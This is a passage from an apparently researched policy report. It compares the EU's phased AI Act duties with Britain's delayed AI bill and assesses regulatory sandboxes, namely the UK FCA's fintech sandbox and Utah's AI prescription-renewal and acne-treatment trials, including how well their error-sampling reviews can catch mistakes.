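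The reported reasons for delay changed from relations with the United States to the bill's scope to economic growth. None was that the government needed to learn more about AI before writing a rule. The British delay is therefore harder to defend than the European one as a way to avoid a mistaken rule. The original bill was also narrow, and its duty to hand over models for testing would have relied less than the EU's high-risk duties on unfinished technical standards.

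### International principles first

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to the risk. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

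On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted international agreement on four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He indicated that common principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and the government has set no timetable for a bill. It hopes the G20 countries will agree to the principles at their summit in November 2027.

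There is a reasonable case for this order, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and Britain alone can do little about how they train them. Common rules would also spare developers from conflicting national ones. But the summit will take place more than three years after the original promise, and a British bill would still have to go through Parliament afterwards. International agreement might also not lead to national law. The United States voted for the United Nations regulation on automated driving without making it law at home. Burnham himself accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

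Binding powers could arrive sooner through the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which it proposed adding a clause in mid-October. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This would deliver much of what the 2024 bill was supposed to do, but Burnham conceded that the cyber bill did not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

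### What AI companies did in Britain meanwhile

Companies voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls this work invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But it points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action if the institute considers a model more dangerous than its developer does. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop a model's release.

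The promised bill probably does not explain much of this cooperation, which continued after the government had nearly ruled the bill out. Companies may value the institute's expertise or its good opinion. Some may even want a law. Burnham told MPs that people in the AI companies had said intervention was needed. The committee is mainly concerned that a company willing to cooperate today could change its mind when a test threatens an important launch.

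### The four tests

It is unknown whether either timetable made AI safer before the duties applied. The best evidence would come from the year before August 2026, when developers of general-purpose models had duties but faced no fines. A researcher could compare how Meta and the code's signers tested and documented new models before and during that year. The comparison would be imperfect because Meta had the same legal duties as the signers and may have followed much of the code without signing it. In Britain, no change in a company's conduct can be clearly traced to the promise of a bill.

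The EU drew some lessons from applying the Act in stages. The Omnibus cites experience with the parts that already applied, and consultations showed where companies needed clearer instructions. But officials knew by April 2025 that the standards were late, and they took seven months to propose a response. The British government has learned a lot about advanced models from its institute's tests, which depended on the institute's staff and the companies' cooperation, not on the announcement of a bill.

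Binding rules came much sooner in the EU. The general-purpose duties began on time with an interim code, while the high-risk duties, which depended on unfinished formal standards, were delayed by 12 to 16 months. This suggests that a usable temporary document can keep a rule on schedule, even if the document is two months late. However, the general-purpose duties also applied to a small number of large developers, who can adapt to a late document more easily than the thousands of companies and 27 sets of national authorities affected by the high-risk duties. Britain has not produced a rule in the almost two and a half years since it promised one, but there is little sign that making the promise caused the delay.

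The EU's dates were hard to change because the Commission, the Parliament and the Council had to pass a new law to do it, which they did only days before the original deadline. That difficulty made the dates worth planning around, but each postponement makes them less useful for planning. British ministers could change their plans by announcing new ones, and they did so repeatedly, so a company had little reason to spend money preparing for the bill.

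## Regulatory sandboxes in British finance and Utah's AI programme

A regulatory sandbox changes the rules immediately for a few companies, whereas a timetable gives all companies notice of a coming rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the world's first sandbox in June 2016 to test new financial products, and more than fifty countries have since set up their own. Utah created one for AI in 2024. The state has let AI systems renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, prescribe acne treatments to new patients.

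### How a sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, a report to the Treasury, proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. A typical sandbox has six steps:

1. A company applies, describing its product and any rule that stands in its way.
2. The regulator selects participants. The FCA, for example, wanted firms that were ready to begin testing.
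3. The regulator relaxes or tailors particular rules for them and leaves the rest in force.
4. It limits the test, for example by capping the number of customers.
5. The company reports its results, and the regulator watches for harm.
6. The test ends, and the company must follow the ordinary rules or stop selling the product.

The safeguards depend on the product. Several British firms tested software that gives financial advice. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* explains that qualified advisers often checked the software's output, and the firms could then correct the algorithm. One firm sent customers an automatic report but told them not to act on it until they received a second notification. In Utah's prescription trials, doctors similarly check the output.

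### The FCA's first year

The FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds of its sandbox and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. FinTech Weekly's *Is it still playtime in the sandbox?* reported that 24 of the 69 applicants in the first round met the criteria.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reviewed the sandbox's first year. According to Central Banking's *UK's FCA claims success after first year of 'sandbox'*, 75 percent of participants completed their tests, and 90 percent of those continued towards a wider launch. Applied to the 24 firms in the first round, these shares mean that 18 completed tests and about 16 headed for a launch, or fewer than one in four applicants. Nobody knows how many of the 16 would have launched without the sandbox. The FCA's press release, *Financial Conduct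 Authority outlines lessons learned in year one*, called the early signs encouraging but said it was too soon to judge the overall impact.

Firms doing regulated business in the FCA's sandbox still had to qualify for authorization, so the FCA relaxed less than the word "sandbox" suggests. It found that small start-ups had particular trouble becoming authorized as insurers or as a type of trading venue, even for a test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its Regulatory Sandbox* (2017). This finding helps regulators see which entry requirements keep small firms out. Those requirements may still be justified, because an insurer that cannot pay claims does a lot of damage.

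### What the fundraising study measured

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of the British sandbox. It examines fundraising because helping start-ups raise money was one of the sandbox's main aims. The researchers' VoxEU summary, *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, explains that investors find it hard to judge a new financial product when they do not know how regulators will treat it.

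The study compares firms that entered the sandbox at different times. Suppose the firms that enter this year raise on average £500,000 more than they did last year, while the firms that will enter next year raise £300,000 more over the same period. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the sandbox, so the estimated effect is £200,000 per firm. A general boom in financial technology that raised funding equally for both groups would not affect the estimate.

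Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. If the second figure is a relative increase, a firm with a 20 percent chance would then have a 30 percent chance. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

Selection is the main difficulty, as it was with the 33/50 pollution programme, because the FCA picked firms that investors would probably have liked anyway. Comparing firms that entered at different times removes much of this problem, since all of them eventually passed the same selection. But firms choose when to apply, and a start-up probably applies when it is nearly ready to launch, which is also when it needs money and can best persuade investors. Some of the 15 percent could therefore reflect when firms applied rather than the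 effect of the sandbox.

Comparing participants with firms still waiting to enter the sandbox could also bias the estimated effect downwards, if the waiting firms gained from the sandbox too. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence that it also benefited the wider industry.

None of these outcomes measures harm to consumers. A firm that sells people unsuitable loans can still raise money, survive for years and hold several patents. Investors may even pay more for a firm because it has permission to do something its competitors cannot. To find out whether the sandbox protected customers, a researcher would need data on complaints, losses and compensation per customer at sandbox firms and at similar firms that launched outside it.

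### What a Utah agreement waives

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" (Utah Legislature, 2024). Under these agreements, a company may use AI despite a law or rule that would impede it. An agreement can also give the company time to fix a breach before facing a penalty, or reduce its fines.

The Utah Office of AI Policy cannot grant a company relief from a rule on its own. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and that only the legislature or that agency can change the rule for everyone. According to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, a company must show that it has the technical skill to run the product, enough money, and a workable plan to monitor and reduce the risks. It must also show that the likely benefits to consumers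 outweigh those risks and that the size and length of the test are appropriate to them. Before signing, the office also tests whether it can make the product behave improperly.

In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite its title. In it, the licensing agency promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorize a renewal, which normally requires a licensed professional. The agency also waived some duties of telehealth providers.

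The agency also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal by the AI, if they have no direct contact with the patient. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". The text of the standards may be unchanged, but patients have less protection when the agency has agreed not to enforce them. Patients can still sue, and companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money.

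In return, Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It sends the office a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, any complaints, and a random sample of cases. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

### How much the acne trial can reveal

Nolla Health's acne trial goes further than renewals because the AI decides on a patient's first treatment, so the trial has tight limits. The AI can prescribe only creams and similar treatments applied to the skin, and only for milder acne. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the trial at 12 months from launch and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of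 service.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office describes somewhat different stages for this type of trial. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases" in which the AI and the physicians agreed at least 95 percent of the time and no patient got past a required block. The last stage is a monthly sample of at least 10 percent.

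If the AI makes a certain error in a share p of cases, the chance that n reviewed cases include at least one such error is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If an error occurs in one case out of 100, a review of 100 cases has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one. The table uses the same calculation for both trials. For the weekly sample, it assumes that Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 10 percent of them.

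| Stage | Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 error | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, approval before prescribing | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| Acne, review afterwards | 400 | 98% | 33% |
| Acne, sample in one week | 20 | 18% | 2% |
| Acne, samples over one year | 1,040 | Over 99% | 65% |
| Renewals, approval before prescribing | 250 | 92% | 22% |
| Renewals, review afterwards | 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |

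The first stage of the acne trial protects its 100 patients well but cannot show that the AI is safe. Even if the physicians find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. By the 500th patient, they will almost certainly have seen an error that occurs once in 100 cases, but there is a 61 percent chance that they will not have seen one that occurs once in 1,000. They would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

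Sampling adds knowledge slowly and lets most errors through. At 200 prescriptions a week, an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would happen about ten times a year, and the physician would probably check only one of them.

These figures are optimistic because they assume reviewers recognize every error. If physicians notice only 70 percent of errors, the chance of detecting a 1-in-100 error in the first stage falls from 63 percent to about 50 percent. No reviewer can spot an error that depends on something the patient left out. A software update can also introduce new errors after the closest checking has ended.

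Whether a rare error matters depends on how much harm it does. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes irritation, and the patient can stop using it. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which one wrong renewal in 1,000 could be fatal. The office considers starting a treatment riskier than continuing one, which is true for the same drug. But by severity alone, the case for thousands of reviews is stronger for the renewal trial.

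### What the renewal trial found

Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The agreement required a physician to approve renewals for the first 250 patients and to review renewals for the next 1,000 after they were issued. After that, physicians would check 5 to 10 percent each month.

In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. An outside team had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office thought them unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

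In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations, which means they disagreed with six or seven for every 100 requests. The sample was small, and the physicians worked with Doctronic.

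In its application, Doctronic had cited a study of 500 telehealth visits in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2 percent of cases. The lower figure in Utah shows why a regulator should want results from actual use, although it does not refute the study, because the tasks were different.

A disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong. Utah said in slides for its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. This is the most useful comparison so far, because it measures the AI against ordinary medical practice instead of perfection. But even if the AI and the reviewers disagree no more often than the reviewers do among themselves, the AI's mistakes could be more harmful. For example, two doctors may differ over whether to see a patient again before renewing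 an allergy spray, while the AI may overlook a dangerous drug interaction.

The measures in Doctronic's agreement included how often it matched physicians' decisions, but the agreement set no minimum rate. A later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, required 98 percent at one stage and 99 percent at the next, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Doctronic's 91 percent would not have met either threshold, or the 95 percent that the office now describes for trials like Nolla's.

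### The medical board objects

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a law firm article, says that the board strongly recommended suspending the trial. The state replied the next day with the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which says that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter and defends each agreement as a controlled and temporary test.

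The trial continued, but the state changed its rules. Originally, Doctronic could ask to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. With about 190 drugs on the list, that averaged little more than one prescription per drug, so physicians might have reviewed hundreds of renewals for common blood pressure pills and none for a rarer medicine. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

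Another question was whether the AI should see a patient's medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of AI Policy asked what information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. That is a sensible baseline, since demanding more of the AI than of doctors would need a reason. The state later listed better access to records among its improvements to the trial.

The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office before approval. In October 2026 the state also announced partnerships with outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026). Both are clear improvements, but they would have been more valuable in 2025, before the first patient used the system.

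### Has an agreement led to a permanent rule?

In December 2024 Utah signed its first regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat, whose app was meant to support teenage students' mental health. If the app strayed into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, the company would get 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

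In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which the office supported. The law limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The office says the law also gave companies a defined way to offer such chatbots in Utah. Legislators passed it only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, too soon for the 12-month trial to have produced much evidence. The law more likely grew out of the same policy work as the agreement than out of the trial's results.

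No prescription trial has led to a permanent rule. The office lists recent laws it has supported on chatbots, disclosure, deepfakes and social media data, but none on AI prescribing. The oldest of these trials began treating patients less than a year ago, so it is too early to call this a failure. The office must report its findings and recommend legislation to lawmakers each November, which gives them a regular opportunity to act.

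### When a trial becomes an exemption

A sandbox can turn into a standing exemption. A company that earns money under relaxed rules will want to keep them, and a state that has promoted the trial may not want to end it. Competitors outside the sandbox must still follow the old rule, and the regulator feels less pressure to replace it because the company that complained most about it is now exempt.

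Utah has already loosened its time limits. Doctronic's agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now says it may grant two, so a trial can last three years. The office has also approved at least five health care trials. Each covers a single company and a defined task, but together they could come to function as a licensing system for medical AI that the legislature never designed.

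The office replies that no company has a right to stay and the ordinary rules return in full when an agreement ends. *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, adds that a sandbox tests the rules as well as the product. If patients do just as well without a step in the renewal process, the state can drop that step for everyone.

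This is a good answer if the trial is designed to produce such a finding. Doctronic's agreement specifies how the trial moves from one stage to the next, but not what result would lead the state to change the law or abandon the idea. The state could decide this in advance, for instance by promising to propose a general rule if serious errors in 5,000 renewals are no more common than among doctors, and otherwise to end the trial. It would then grant extensions only to finish collecting the data.

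The European Union's AI Act relaxes the rules less. It requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026, in which an authority helps companies comply with the law rather than waiving it. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act but remains liable for damage to others.

US Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would go much further than Utah's programme. It would let companies obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). ChatGPT has been public for only four years, so a ten-year waiver would outlast several generations of the product being tested and be hard to distinguish from a permanent exemption.

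### The four tests

No one knows whether either sandbox made products safer. A fair test in Utah would compare the AI with ordinary care, in which some patients run out of medicine because they cannot reach a doctor. The state could get a much better answer by randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or the usual process, then comparing missed doses, harmful interactions and hospital visits. The most serious harms are rare, so the study would need many thousands of patients. In Britain, even a simple comparison of complaints would improve on the existing evidence.

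Both regulators learned something they could use. The FCA learned where its entry requirements blocked small firms. Utah collects the same figures every month and has used what it learned to improve later agreements. For example, the 12 months in Doctronic's agreement began at signing, so almost three months passed before any patient used the system, whereas Nolla's 12 months begin at launch. The weakness is that companies supply most of the data and have a reason to pass fewer cases to doctors, whose time they pay for. The outside evaluators should help with this.

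Neither sandbox has clearly brought a binding rule closer. That is a less suitable test for the FCA's sandbox, which mainly helped firms operate under existing rules. It is too early to tell whether Utah's trials will delay a rule on medical AI.

Utah can revise its agreements easily. All parties must sign any change to Nolla's safety protocol, but the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so the company has little choice but to accept reasonable changes. As with NHTSA's staged exemption for Zoox, revision will become harder as more customers depend on the service. Closing a trial that renews heart medicine for 50,000 people could be dangerous, rather than just inconvenient as it would be in a trial with 500 acne patients.
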